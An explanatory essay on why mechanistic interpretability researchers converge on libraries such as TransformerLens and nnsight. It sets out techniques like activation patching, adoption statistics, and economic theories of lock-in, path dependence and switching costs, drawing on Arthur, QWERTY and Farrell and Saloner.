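# Why Researchers Converge on the Same Interpretability Software: Lock-in or Shared Judgement

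## What interpretability libraries do and how widely they are shared

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Training produces millions or billions of numerical weights that nobody wrote by hand or labelled. To learn what they do, researchers run the network on chosen inputs, record the numbers it computes along the way, alter some of them, and see how the output changes. Interpretability libraries are the software packages that make this practical. There are many, but a few have become the usual choice. *Survey of tools for mechanistic interpretability of transformer language models* (Nakauchi, 2026) calls two of them, TransformerLens and nnsight, the established standards for looking inside language models, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) presents TransformerLens as a key practical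 tool.

Researchers may use the same interpretability software because it is sound, but many technologies have spread for other reasons. Knowing what the software does makes it easier to judge which reasons apply here.

### Reading and changing activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A series of layers then adjusts these lists. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron, which processes each token's list separately. The model uses the last layer's numbers to compute a score for every token that could come next. Any value the network computes between input and output is an activation. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the list of numbers at one layer and one token position,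 which is the most common case.

Recording activations gives limited evidence, because a network can contain information that has no effect on its answer. So researchers also intervene, and activation patching is one of the main methods. For example, a model might complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher saves the activations from the Eiffel Tower prompt, then runs the Colosseum prompt, replacing the activation at one layer and one token position with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the Eiffel Tower answer. If it still answers "Rome", the relevant information is somewhere else.

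Lincroft and colleagues built a browser tool in which a learner performs the patch by dragging one cell of a grid onto another. Their demonstration shows that reading an activation and patching it can give different results. When they translated the layer-20 activation at the word "Tower" into its closest vocabulary entries, "France" came first and "Paris" third. But the model answered "Paris" when they patched the same activation into the Colosseum prompt. One such success is weak evidence about the model in general, because other activations might have worked just as well and another pair of landmarks might behave differently. Researchers therefore run patching experiments across many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

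Ablation removes a component's normal contribution to a model. The researcher replaces the component's output with zeros, its average over many inputs, or its value on some other input, and measures how the model's performance changes.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address a different problem, which is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. An SAE is a second, smaller neural network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, in the hope that a person can name each feature. In *MURANO*, for example, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) fed six sentences containing the word "California" through an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B model and ranked the features by how strongly they responded to that word. They then added the vector for one feature to the model's activations at layer 20 while it was generating text.

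These techniques all need access to the network between its steps. According to *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), all research on the internals of trained networks follows this one pattern, in which the experimenter inserts code between computations that somebody else wrote. The place where that code attaches is called a hook. PyTorch, the programming framework under most of this work, has its own hooks. A user attaches a function to part of the network, and PyTorch calls the function whenever that part runs. If the function returns a new value, that value replaces the old one; otherwise the computation continues as before.

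A researcher can therefore do everything described so far without an interpretability library, but it is tedious. Different models use different names for the same part, so code written for one fails on another. For example, Dumas (2025) points out in *nnterp* that GPT-2 and LLaMA keep their layers at different addresses. The researcher also has to write a separate hook for each point of access and remember to remove it afterwards.

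### Where the libraries came from

The design that most users now meet goes back to a tool available only inside Anthropic, the AI company. In December 2021, *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this tool, which the company used to study its own models. The largest of those models ran across several machines, where ordinary PyTorch hooks in a notebook were not enough. Garcon gave each model a set of named "probe points". Researchers could attach a function to a probe point to read the activation there or change it, for example by setting a neuron to zero. Garcon took about 1,000 lines of code on top of Anthropic's existing systems.

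Elhage and colleagues wrote that they used their company's private tool for essentially all of their interpretability work, including on small models that did not require it. They said it gave them a consistent interface and less waiting for models to load. This is only one company's account of one tool, but it is an early case of a whole team converging on shared software, and the stated reasons are all about convenience.

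Neel Nanda, one of Garcon's authors, left Anthropic, tried to do independent research, and found nothing comparable outside. In a note in the TransformerLens documentation Nanda recalls being "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling", and credits Garcon's interface as a heavy influence. The public repository dates from August 2022. TransformerLens originally worked by reimplementation. Its developers rewrote each supported model in a single uniform form, with the same hooks under the same names everywhere, so that an experiment on one model would run on another with little change. The price was that somebody had to rewrite every new architecture by hand, and the copy could differ slightly from the original. (Version 3.0, which Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, announced in April 2026, wraps the original model instead.)

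nnsight, which first appeared in late 2023 from a group centred on Northeastern University, leaves the original model alone and wraps it. The user writes ordinary PyTorch expressions inside a marked block of code, and nnsight collects them into a graph of operations that it weaves into the model's own computation. It can also send that graph to a shared remote service, the National Deep Inference Fabric, so that people without large computers can experiment on very large models. Dumas sets out the trade-off against reimplementation. Wrapping preserves the model's exact behaviour, but the inconsistent names come along with it, and so do changes made upstream. When Hugging Face, whose library supplies the code for most open models, altered what certain layers return, many interpretability experiments broke without any error message. Dumas wrote nnterp, a thin layer over nnsight, to supply uniform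 names and automatic checks.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues' *pyvene* lets users specify in a configuration what to change in a model and where, instead of programming the intervention. They can then share the altered model with others. According to its description on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, pyvene works on any PyTorch model without new model classes. SAELens handles the training, loading and analysis of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). According to Nakauchi, it grew out of TransformerLens, and the TransformerLens developers moved their own SAE code into it when they released version 2.0.

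These packages are only partly rivals. TransformerLens, nnsight and pyvene compete to provide access to activations, while SAELens handles a later step. *Interpreto* (2025), which introduces another library, puts nnsight, nnterp and TransformerLens in a single row of its comparison. Newer packages also tend to build on older ones. Murano, the library from the California example, runs on nnterp and nnsight and uses SAELens for its autoencoders.

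### How many people use them

TransformerLens had 19,350 weekly downloads as of 30 April 2026, according to DepScope's *transformer-lens* page. DepScope's *sae-lens* page listed 18,241 weekly downloads for SAELens on 1 May, and its *nnsight* page listed 6,807 for nnsight on 20 March. The most recent count for pyvene is older, at 2,079 downloads for a whole month around April 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *pyvene* page.

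The download totals don't rank researchers' preferences, because SAELens lists TransformerLens as a dependency. Anyone who installs SAELens on a fresh machine also downloads TransformerLens, even if they never use it directly. If every SAELens download had included TransformerLens, only about 1,100 of the 19,350 TransformerLens downloads would have come from people who requested it by name. The real number is probably much higher, since upgrading SAELens may not download TransformerLens again, but the totals aren't enough to calculate it.

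The download counts would be rough even without that overlap. PyPI does not display them, and the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* gives the reasons. Caches on users' machines lower the counts, automated scripts raise them, and unofficial mirrors can do either. The guide adds that many downloads do not mean a project is good.

A count of projects that depend on a library comes closer to measuring real use. In a 2025 comment on the funding site Manifund, Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali said that over 500 public GitHub repositories relied on TransformerLens, including code from Meta, Redwood Research, Apollo Research and the evaluation group now known as METR. Ali was endorsing a request for money to maintain the library, so the figure should be treated with some caution, though it is easy to check. A bigger problem is that we can't work out the library's share of use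 without knowing how many comparable projects use nnsight, plain PyTorch hooks, or private code inside companies. The 500 repositories may also include a fair number of course exercises and abandoned experiments.

GitHub stars, which are public bookmarks, are even weaker evidence of use. TransformerLens had 954 in May 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms. pyvene had 732 around April 2025, and nnsight had 820 on SourcePulse's *nnsight* page in February 2026. pyvene and nnsight have similar star counts, but their download rates, measured a year apart, differ more than tenfold, so many people evidently bookmark software they do not install.

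The trends are perhaps more informative than the levels. In June 2024, Ecosyste.ms' *nnsight* page showed 2,970 downloads a month, less than half of what nnsight now gets in a week. Ecosyste.ms' *sae-lens* page from the same month showed 2,577 for SAELens, which was then about two months old. Libraries that arrive late can clearly find users in this field. But the number of researchers may also have grown, so nnsight's rise is not evidence that anyone left TransformerLens for it. No count records why a user chose a library or which alternatives they looked at first.

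### Interface, method and finding

Wide use of a library also doesn't show that the field trusts its methods. Users of a library share an interface, which is a way of reaching activations. They may or may not share a method, which is a procedure together with a view of what its result measures, or a finding, which is a conclusion about a particular model.

An interpretability library can shorten the code for an experiment without changing the experiment itself. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues set three neurons in the model Llama 3.1 8B to a fixed value, which made it output "lie" instead of "truth". This intervention took six lines of code with PyTorch hooks and three with nnsight.

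Bayat Makou and colleagues provide the reverse case, in which the software stays the same and the conclusions differ. They used Murano to revisit Wang and colleagues' 2023 analysis of GPT-2 small, one of the best-known results in the field. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had traced this behaviour to several groups of attention heads, including three "name movers" that attend to the right name and copy it into the output. Bayat Makou and colleagues used the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one as their score.

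Bayat Makou and colleagues first tested the heads by patching. They replaced one head's output at a time, at the final token, with its output on a corrupted prompt, and held all the other heads at their original values. The three name movers produced the three largest drops in the score, which on its own suggests that the model relies on them. The researchers then ablated the same three heads together by replacing their outputs with averages, and the score rose slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520. That result alone suggests that the model can do without these heads, but the researchers say only that it does not show the heads to be necessary.

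The two results are compatible because the two procedures measure different things. The other heads can react to the damage in an ordinary ablation, but not while they are frozen. Nanda's list of open problems, *200 COP in MI*, describes "backup heads" in the same task, which take over when a researcher ablates a main one. Such backup would explain the flat score, although using an average as the replacement may also have mattered. Either way, two people could run the same software on the same model and disagree about whether the name movers matter, simply because one patches and the other ablates.

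Using the same method also doesn't guarantee the same finding. Wang and colleagues had reported that another group of heads, the S-inhibition heads, influences the name movers by changing what they attend to. When Bayat Makou and colleagues patched that pathway, the score fell for two of the three name movers, by 28.9% and 22.8% of the gap between the clean and corrupted prompts, and rose by 4.9% for the third.

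The three levels are not fully independent, because an interface can help spread a method. Nakauchi lists patching utilities among the main functions of TransformerLens, and a method that takes one line of code will attract people who would never have built it themselves. But the adoption figures at best count users of an interface. Concluding that researchers share a judgement that patching or ablation measures what its users think it measures would require evidence about why people chose as they did.

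Download totals cannot show why researchers converged on the same libraries. If every researcher had studied the validation evidence and picked the library whose methods held up best, TransformerLens and nnsight might well be as widely used as they are now. This would be convergence by judgement. But the totals could look exactly the same under convergence by convenience, where researchers took whichever library their first tutorial used, stayed with it because their old code depended on it, and recommended it to their students. Explaining the convergence therefore requires identifying its possible causes and the evidence that would distinguish each from the others.

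## How early adoption feeds on itself

A library can become the standard simply because each new user makes it more worth using for the next, an effect economists call increasing returns to adoption. Alfred Marshall speculated in 1890 that if several competing firms all had increasing returns, the market would go to whichever got "a good start", but this left open which firm that would be. In *Increasing Returns*, the economist W. Brian Arthur proposes treating a market's growth as a process with chance events and working out how often each competitor wins. Arthur wrote this up as a working paper in 1983, and four leading journals rejected it before the *Economic Journal* published it in 1989.

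### Arthur's model

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) considered two technologies, A and B, that compete for the same adopters. Adopters arrive one at a time, and each permanently chooses one technology. There are two types of adopter, R-types who naturally prefer A and S-types who prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each adopter's payoff is the sum of a fixed preference for the chosen technology and a bonus for every person who already uses it.

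| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type (prefers A) | aR + r·nA | bR + r·nB |
| S-type (prefers B) | aS + s·nA | bS + s·nB |

Here nA and nB are the numbers of people already using each technology. The a's and b's are the fixed likings, so aR is larger than bR, and bS is larger than aS. Each existing user adds r to an R-type's payoff and s to an S-type's, and r and s are both positive when returns are increasing.

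At the start nobody uses either technology, so everyone follows their own taste. Later the bonus can outweigh taste. An S-type will choose A when aS + s·nA is greater than bS + s·nB, which rearranges to:

nA − nB > (bS − aS) / s

The left side is A's lead in users, and the right side is how much more S-types like B than A, divided by what one extra user is worth to them. Douglas Puffert, an economic historian who surveyed this literature, gives an example in which each type values its favourite at 10 and the alternative at 8, and every ten users add 1 to a technology's payoff. The difference in preference is 2 and each user is worth 0.1, so S-types choose A once it is more than 20 users ahead.

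From then on everybody chooses A, and each newcomer adds to A's lead, which makes A still more attractive to the next S-type. B has a matching threshold, at which R-types start choosing B. Between the two thresholds, each R-type who arrives raises A's lead by one and each S-type lowers it by one. If people keep arriving, a long enough run of one type will eventually carry the lead over a threshold, so the market always locks in.

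Without increasing returns, r and s are zero and everyone always follows their own taste. Market share then reflects people's preferences, so if half the arrivals prefer A, A ends up with about half the users. People assume roughly this when they treat a library's popularity as a sign of its quality.

According to Arthur, markets with increasing returns are unpredictable, because you cannot tell which technology will win from how many people prefer each one. They are also non-ergodic, meaning that early accidents do not average out over time. The same hundred people could make technology A win if they arrived in one order and technology B win if they arrived in another.

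These adoption processes are also inflexible. With Puffert's numbers, once A leads by 100 users, reviving B would require paying S-types more than 8 each to choose it, and R-types more than 12. At a lead of 200, the amounts rise to 18 and 22, so reviving B gets more expensive the longer people wait. *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories* (Dolfsma and Leydesdorff, 2009) reports simulations in which lock-in usually survived even when the strength of the network effects changed by orders of magnitude. When a break-out was forced, the market tended to tip to the other technology instead of settling into a balance.

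The fourth property is possible inefficiency. This doesn't really show up in the basic model, where either outcome pleases one group and disappoints the other, so Arthur used a second example in which everyone has the same tastes. Each of the first ten adopters of A gains 10, each of the next ten gains 11, and so on. For B, the gain starts at 4 but rises by 3 with every ten adopters. The first person chooses A because 10 is more than 4, and A's advantage grows as others do the same. Each adopter chooses the option that offers more at the time, but a hundred adopters of A gain 1,450 in total, while a hundred adopters of B would have gained 1,750.

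### Two imaginary libraries

Suppose interpretability researchers choose between two imaginary libraries, A and B. 55% of newcomers prefer A, neither library has any users yet, and whichever gets N users ahead locks in. The chance that A wins is then:

1 / (1 + (0.45/0.55)^N)

This is a special case of the gambler's ruin, which gives the odds that a gambler making repeated small bets reaches a target before going broke. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* describes the general version, in which the two thresholds can lie at different distances and one side can start ahead. The same random walk also gives the average number of arrivals before lock-in.

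| Lead needed for lock-in (N) | Chance that A wins | Average arrivals before lock-in | Chance that A wins if B starts with 3 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 23 | 38% |
| 10 | 88% | 76 | 77% |
| 20 | 98% | 193 | 97% |

In a real field, an observer can see which library won but not what people preferred. Suppose they know that preferences split 55 to 45 but have no idea which library the majority favored. With N = 20, learning that A won should make them 98% confident that the majority preferred A, but with N = 5 they should be only 73% confident. N is the gap in taste divided by the value of each extra user, so it is small when returns to adoption are strong, and at N = 1 the first person to arrive decides for everyone. A library's win is therefore weaker evidence of what researchers would have chosen on the merits when they gain more from using what others use.

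The size of A's majority also doesn't show how many people prefer it. With N at 5, lock-in happens after about 23 people on average. If another thousand then arrive, all of them will pick A, including about 450 who would have preferred B. A count of users would include all thousand, even though they would have picked A whatever they thought of it.

People can also prefer a tool without having judged it to be better. The model uses a single number for how much an R-type likes A, and the mathematics is the same whether that number reflects validation studies or just memorable hook names. Even at N = 20, then, A's victory is good evidence that most people preferred it, but no evidence about why.

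Arthur's model assumes that adopters choose once and can have only one technology, whereas a researcher can install two libraries in an afternoon and use each for what it does best. Under strict lock-in, the losing library would also get no new users, but nnsight's downloads have grown severalfold since 2024. This growth suggests that TransformerLens hadn't locked in the whole field by then. It could still have locked in some kinds of work, such as experiments on small models, while researchers adopted nnsight for others.

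### Where increasing returns come from

Arthur's r and s lump together several quite different benefits, which would not all have the same effect on a research field.

The economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro analysed network effects, where the benefit comes from being compatible with other users. A railway that uses the same track gauge as its neighbours can send trains straight through, so new railways nearly always copied the neighbouring gauge, even when their engineers favoured another. Two researchers who use the same interpretability library can likewise run each other's notebooks and read each other's code without translating it. This benefit is mostly local, because it depends far more on what your collaborators use than on what strangers use. Puffert describes a similar pattern in farming, where pesticide drifting from neighbouring fields kills the insects that an alternative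 method of pest control relies on. Neighbouring farms therefore end up with the same method, while different districts may not. If network effects were the main force behind software choice in interpretability, we would expect researchers to use the same library as the rest of their group, and groups to differ from one another.

Learning by using means that a tool improves as people work with it. Users of a library report bugs, request support for new models and notice when a result looks wrong. This makes it harder to tell whether a library is popular because it is good, since popularity also improves it. After several years a widely used library may be more reliable than its rivals, even if its initial lead was luck. Puffert cites Robin Cowan's history of nuclear power, in which the light-water reactor got ahead because the United States was in a hurry to show peaceful uses of the atom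 and already had a submarine design to adapt. Engineers then gained so much experience with it that it became the sensible choice for new plants. Cowan argued that other designs might have been better with the same amount of work, but nobody did that work, so we can't be sure.

Complementary products also make a technology more valuable, as when a local shop rents tapes that fit a video recorder. For an interpretability library, these products are the packages other people build on it, such as SAELens on TransformerLens or nnterp on nnsight.

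Finally, people may choose a tool because they expect others to. A doctoral student starting a three-year project wants a library that somebody will still maintain when the project ends, and the one that everyone else seems to be adopting looks safest. If enough students reason this way, they will be right, whatever the library's other merits. Arthur found that rational expectations about later adopters can make lock-in more likely. The student may have no view about the library's quality, whereas in an information cascade people copy others' choices because they take them as evidence of quality.

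Nobody can give a value of N for real libraries without measuring these benefits. Network effects alone seem unlikely to make N very small, because researchers can easily use two libraries side by side. But the benefits add up, and an early lead helps with all of them.

### How much a head start is worth

The last column of the table above roughly shows the first-mover advantage. When N is 5 and B already has three users by the time A appears, A's chances fall from 73% to 38%, even though most people prefer A. When N is 20, the same three users make almost no difference.

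The standard railway gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches comes from the mining tramway in northern England where the engineer George Stephenson got his early experience. Engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge, but according to Puffert, every region that has replaced a mixture of gauges with a single one has settled on one of the earliest.

With video recorders, however, the early leader lost. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS machines arrived there in the summer of 1977 and were outselling Betamax within months. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis attribute this to playing time. The first Betamax tapes held one hour, which is too short for a film, while the VHS machine that RCA launched in America could record for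 four hours.

Increasing returns probably helped VHS as well. Puffert cites work by Cusumano and colleagues, who found that manufacturers and distributors backed VHS partly because they saw others doing so and expected it to become the standard. But this feedback favored VHS, the latecomer. An advantage that buyers care about and can easily see seems able to overcome a head start.

The most accurate interpretability methods may not become the most widely used, because researchers can easily miss small differences in accuracy. If a new library lets them study a model too large for their own computer, they will notice on the first day, but they may never notice that its method gives the right answer slightly more often.

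### The QWERTY dispute

The typewriter keyboard made this theory famous. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) begins with Christopher Latham Sholes's early machines, whose metal typebars jammed when a typist struck certain keys in quick succession. Sholes rearranged the letters by trial and error to reduce the jams, and Remington took over manufacturing in 1873. QWERTY was still weakly established at the start of the 1880s, when the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 of these machines. Rival machines soon appeared without typebars, so they didn't need the layout. Some used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row had ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. But between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began offering QWERTY too.

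David's explanation was touch typing, which people developed on Remington's keyboard in the late 1880s. Offices then had a reason to buy machines that trained typists could use, and new typists had a reason to learn the layout most offices used. Because manufacturers could change their keys cheaply and typists could not easily change their habits, manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists. David concluded that competition had driven the industry too early into "standardization on the wrong system". As evidence that the system was wrong, David cited wartime US Navy experiments with a layout that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. According to the Navy, the extra speed paid for a typist's retraining within ten days.

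Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there was virtually no evidence that the Dvorak keyboard was superior. They went through the details again for a general audience in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak, and their speed rose by 75%, while 18 who practised on QWERTY gained only 28%. But the report compared the Dvorak typists' first test with their last, while for the QWERTY typists it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which hid a good part of their improvement. Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies at the time and reportedly ran this one in person.

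A better-controlled test in the 1950s, for the US General Services Administration, found the opposite. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the new layout. After that they improved more slowly than ten matched typists practising on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis also pointed out that computer users need little more than retraining to switch layouts, and that few people switch.

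This was a strong reply to the claim that the market had made an expensive mistake, but a weaker one to David's account of how QWERTY won. Puffert notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed the role of independent typing schools. They suggested that rival manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, but gave no evidence that any did so when it mattered. Puffert also cites the ergonomics expert Donald Norman's estimate that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than the alternatives. If that is right, history could have left us with a slightly worse keyboard that is still not worth replacing.

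In the newest contribution, *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) dispute that the story began with an accident. They argue that QWERTY was close to the best possible layout for Sholes's machine. Its typebars hung in a ring, and two neighbouring bars were liable to jam if the typist used them one after the other, so Sholes put letters that rarely occur together on neighbouring bars. Typing the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* would use neighbouring bars in succession only 146 times with the QWERTY arrangement, compared with 2,358 times with Dvorak's.

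Galbraith and Kay take this as a reason to stop using QWERTY as the model case of path dependence. It does show that the layout was not a fluke. But the original reason for adopting it in the 1870s no longer applied once typebars were gone, and path dependence is largely about choices that outlast their reasons. The same could happen with an interpretability library if researchers kept using it for models very different from those its design suited. Software maintainers, however, have an option that keyboards don't allow. They can replace a library's internals and keep its users, much as the TransformerLens developers did in version 3.0.

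### Three degrees of path dependence

In much of the argument over QWERTY, people misunderstood each other because "history matters" can mean several things. Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three degrees of path dependence in their 1995 paper.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, as when a field settles on one of two libraries that give the same results for the same effort. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out to have been a bad one, but nobody could have known that at the time. Researchers might adopt a library and discover years later that a method it made popular gives misleading answers on some kinds of model. In third-degree path dependence, the mistake is avoidable. People stay with the worse option even though they know about a better one, or could have found out about it, and the benefits of choosing it outweigh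 the drawbacks.

Even the harmless kind of path dependence means that we can't infer a library's merit from its popularity, since the other library could just as easily have become the popular one. But third-degree path dependence would matter more for a scientific tool, because researchers would still be publishing conclusions from an inferior method when they had good evidence for a better one and could realistically switch. Being stuck with a misleading method, which puts false claims into the literature, would be worse than being stuck with a clumsy interface, which wastes time.

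Liebowitz and Margolis think third-degree cases are rare, mainly because when a better path exists, somebody can usually make money by moving people onto it. In Arthur's second example, a company that owned technology B could pay the first adopters to choose it and recover the money from later ones. If everyone could see the whole table of payoffs and expected plenty of others to join, they might all pick B from the start.

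This argument works less well for research software. Puffert points out that Arthur's example assumed "unsponsored" technologies, which nobody owns or promotes, and a library that researchers download for free is close to that. Its developers can't pay early users now and recover the loss by charging later ones. A grant can partly replace that subsidy, but the funder has to know which library deserves it. Foresight is also limited in a young field. Researchers may settle on a library before anyone knows how well its methods hold up, although that would be a second-degree case.

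There is less reason to rule out third-degree lock-in here than in the market for video recorders, but it is still hard to prove. Perhaps the best candidate in the historical literature is the small coal wagon that British railways used until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert cites estimates by Scott that larger, modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. But the collieries owned many of the old wagons, regulations protected the owners, and the railways would have saved little until most of them were replaced. The small wagons stayed in use until the government nationalised both industries after the Second World War. Puffert is still not certain that this was a third-degree case, because Scott did not work out what it would have cost to change the rules earlier.

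To make the same charge against an interpretability library, someone would have to show that a rival's methods were more accurate, that researchers could have known this when they chose, and that the improvement was worth the time and effort of switching. Accuracy is probably the hardest of these to show. Economists have argued about QWERTY for forty years, even though typing speed can be measured in words per minute. When patching and ablation gave different impressions of the name-mover heads in GPT-2 small, researchers had no comparable measure to settle which was more accurate.

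The comparison would also have to allow for learning by using. Thousands of users have looked for bugs in a popular library, so it might now beat a rival that would have been better with the same attention. Liebowitz and Margolis object that nobody can prove or refute claims about what might have been, such as how good electric cars would be if engineers had worked on them for a century. That seems right, but it also means that the popular library's present superiority wouldn't show that the field chose well in the first place.

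Galbraith and Kay mention a test for true path dependence that requires the starting conditions to still matter after a very long time, and they warn that slow innovation can look much the same. TransformerLens has been public only since August 2022, which is too short a time to tell whether researchers cannot leave their standard library or have not yet had a good enough reason to.

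## Switching costs and what lowers them

Researchers may keep using a library they would not choose today because switching takes time. Switching is worthwhile only if it saves more time over the remaining work than it takes. If a rival library would save two hours a week and moving to it takes forty hours, a researcher breaks even after twenty weeks. Someone with a year of work ahead should therefore switch, but not someone who has to finish a paper in three months. Newcomers have no old code to convert and must learn some library anyway, so the time it takes to switch keeps existing users in place but gives nobody a reason to join them.

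### When nobody wants to move first

The decision gets harder when people also benefit from using what their colleagues use. In a research group of ten who all use library A, each member might get 10 units of benefit from the library itself and 1 from every colleague who shares it, for a total of 19. Library B is better and gives 13 by itself. If all ten move, each gets 22, but anyone who moves alone gets only 13. A member who expects m of the other nine to move gets 13 + m by moving and 10 + (9 − m) by staying. Even ignoring the time it takes to switch, moving is better only if at least four others also move.

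*Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) examines whether the benefits of a common standard can trap an industry in an inferior one. The two economists found that this cannot happen if everyone has the same preferences and knows it. Suppose the ten in the example decide in turn. The last will switch if the other nine have switched, the ninth can foresee this, and the same reasoning runs back to the first, who can therefore switch safely. But when people are unsure what the others want, the group can get stuck, which Farrell and Saloner called excess inertia. All ten might prefer B while each waits for somebody else to go first.

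Ten people in one lab can agree at a meeting to switch tools. Several hundred strangers have no such way to coordinate, but they also gain less from using the same software. Excess inertia in interpretability is therefore most plausible at an intermediate scale, among groups that exchange code regularly but have no one to decide for them.

A second paper by Farrell and Saloner, *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), considers transitions that have to be gradual because earlier users have already committed themselves. The first people to adopt the new standard bear most of the temporary incompatibility, which may be enough to stop the transition from starting. A market can also switch when it would have done better to stay, if people who move ignore the harm to the users they leave stranded on the old standard. Farrell and Saloner called this excess momentum. So neither loyalty to an old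 library nor a rush to a new one proves that researchers have chosen the better one.

### What a project has tied up

The most visible work in leaving an interpretability library is renaming hooks. In older TransformerLens code, `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` refers to the residual stream (the running total that every layer reads and adds to) as it enters the first layer. nnsight has no such name, so its users reach the same value through the original model's layer names. Renaming is tedious, but mistakes are usually easy to notice because a library that cannot find a hook stops with an error.

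Some renaming mistakes produce no error message. The table in TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* gives `attn.hook_out` as the new name for two old hooks, `hook_attn_out` and `hook_resid_mid`. In the old library, the first held what the attention heads had added, and the second held the running total after that addition. Both are lists of the same length, so code that confuses them can still run. This may be only a slip in the documentation, but anyone who uses that table to convert a notebook by hand could record the wrong quantity without noticing.

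Saved notebooks also contain results. A researcher who has published a number from a notebook will want the converted version to reproduce it, and will have to investigate if it doesn't. This checking can easily take longer than the conversion.

Trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a different kind of investment because producing them takes mostly computing time. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes a release with SAEs for every layer of every Gemma 3 model up to 27 billion parameters. Each SAE is trained on activations from a particular place in a particular model. If a library delivers those activations in another format, the SAE becomes unreliable, and rewriting code won't fix it unless someone also converts the activations back.

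Collaborators also get used to reading code written with a particular library. A supervisor who can spot a mistake in TransformerLens code at a glance may need an hour with nnsight code. Everyone who reads the project's code has built up this familiarity, so one person's decision to switch makes more work for people who had no say in it.

### Converters

Researchers can use one library without abandoning another. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes two ways to live with incompatible systems. One is multi-homing, in which people use several systems, as shops accept several payment cards. The other is a converter, which lets users of one system use what people have made for another, at some cost and perhaps with some loss of quality.

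In the example of the ten researchers, suppose a converter lets someone on library B keep a share s of the benefit from colleagues on A. A person who moves alone then gets 13 + 9s, which is more than 19 once s exceeds two-thirds. Above that share, nobody needs to guess what the others will do, so even an imperfect converter can end excess inertia.

Converters can also make an inefficient market worse, as Farrell and Saloner (1992) showed in *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces*. People who would otherwise have agreed on one system may each keep their favourite and put up with imperfect translation. Farrell and Simcoe add that converters can work poorly for technical reasons. They give the example of device drivers, which translate between an operating system and a printer or keyboard. Experts widely believe that drivers are the most common cause of system failures.

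*The Provision of (Two-Way) Converters in the Transition Process* (Choi, 1995) models a new technology arriving where an old one already has users. A converter between the two helps both groups of users, so each would rather the other paid for it. When the old technology's users end up paying, they wait twice as long as would be best for everyone, because they ignore the benefit to the new users. If the old technology starts with enough users, newcomers keep paying for converters even after they outnumber the old group.

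In Choi's model each user buys a separate converter, but a software converter only has to be written once. This makes it far cheaper per person, but it also gives each user even more reason to wait for someone else to write it. In interpretability, donors have paid for this kind of work. Bryce Meyer, who maintains TransformerLens, applied on Manifund for $10,000 for two months of his own work and $3,000 for a mentee, to build what became the core of version 3.0. Nanda had suggested that Meyer apply, and funded the work for two months.

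nnterp is a converter of a modest kind. It builds on nnsight's own model class and passes it a dictionary of replacements. GPT-2's `transformer.h` and LLaMA's `model.layers` both become `layers`, and the original names keep working. It also smooths over differences in what layers return. Some models' layers return a single block of numbers and others a tuple, a package with the block inside, but `model.layers_output[5]` always gives the block, for reading or for replacement. According to Dumas, the same code then runs on more than 50 model variants.

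When a user loads a model, nnterp tests that outputs have the expected shapes, that each head's attention weights add up to 1, that an intervention changes the output, and that skipping layers does not let information flow from later tokens to earlier ones. Dumas describes these tests as sanity checks that can miss subtle bugs. Reading attention weights requires a slower version of the model's attention code, and a new Hugging Face release that renames one variable could break this feature. The 2025 version did not yet run on nnsight's remote service or provide uniform names for the separate query, key and value vectors inside attention.

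Old TransformerLens notebooks do not run on nnterp, so nnterp does little for someone with years of code to convert. But it lets someone starting a project use uniform names without giving up the original model, which removes one of the main reasons for newcomers to prefer TransformerLens.

### TransformerLens 3.0

Version 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, offers the same combination. Its maintainers kept their uniform names but gave up their own copies of the models. A new component, TransformerBridge, loads the original Hugging Face model and wraps it. For each architecture, an adapter records which part of the original corresponds to each standard component, such as an attention block or a normalisation step, and the bridge places hooks there.

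Larson, who took over as primary maintainer in February 2026, says the biggest problem with earlier versions was the difficulty of adding new models. Support lagged behind the field, and requests piled up. Larson also cites the risk of bugs wherever a rewritten model differed from the original. An adapter takes much less work than a rewritten model. The one for OLMo 3, described in TransformerLens' *olmo3 module*, reuses the adapter for OLMo 2 because Hugging Face's code handles the only difference between the two models. The library went from roughly two dozen model families at the 2.0 release to 48 architectures and about 9,000 models.

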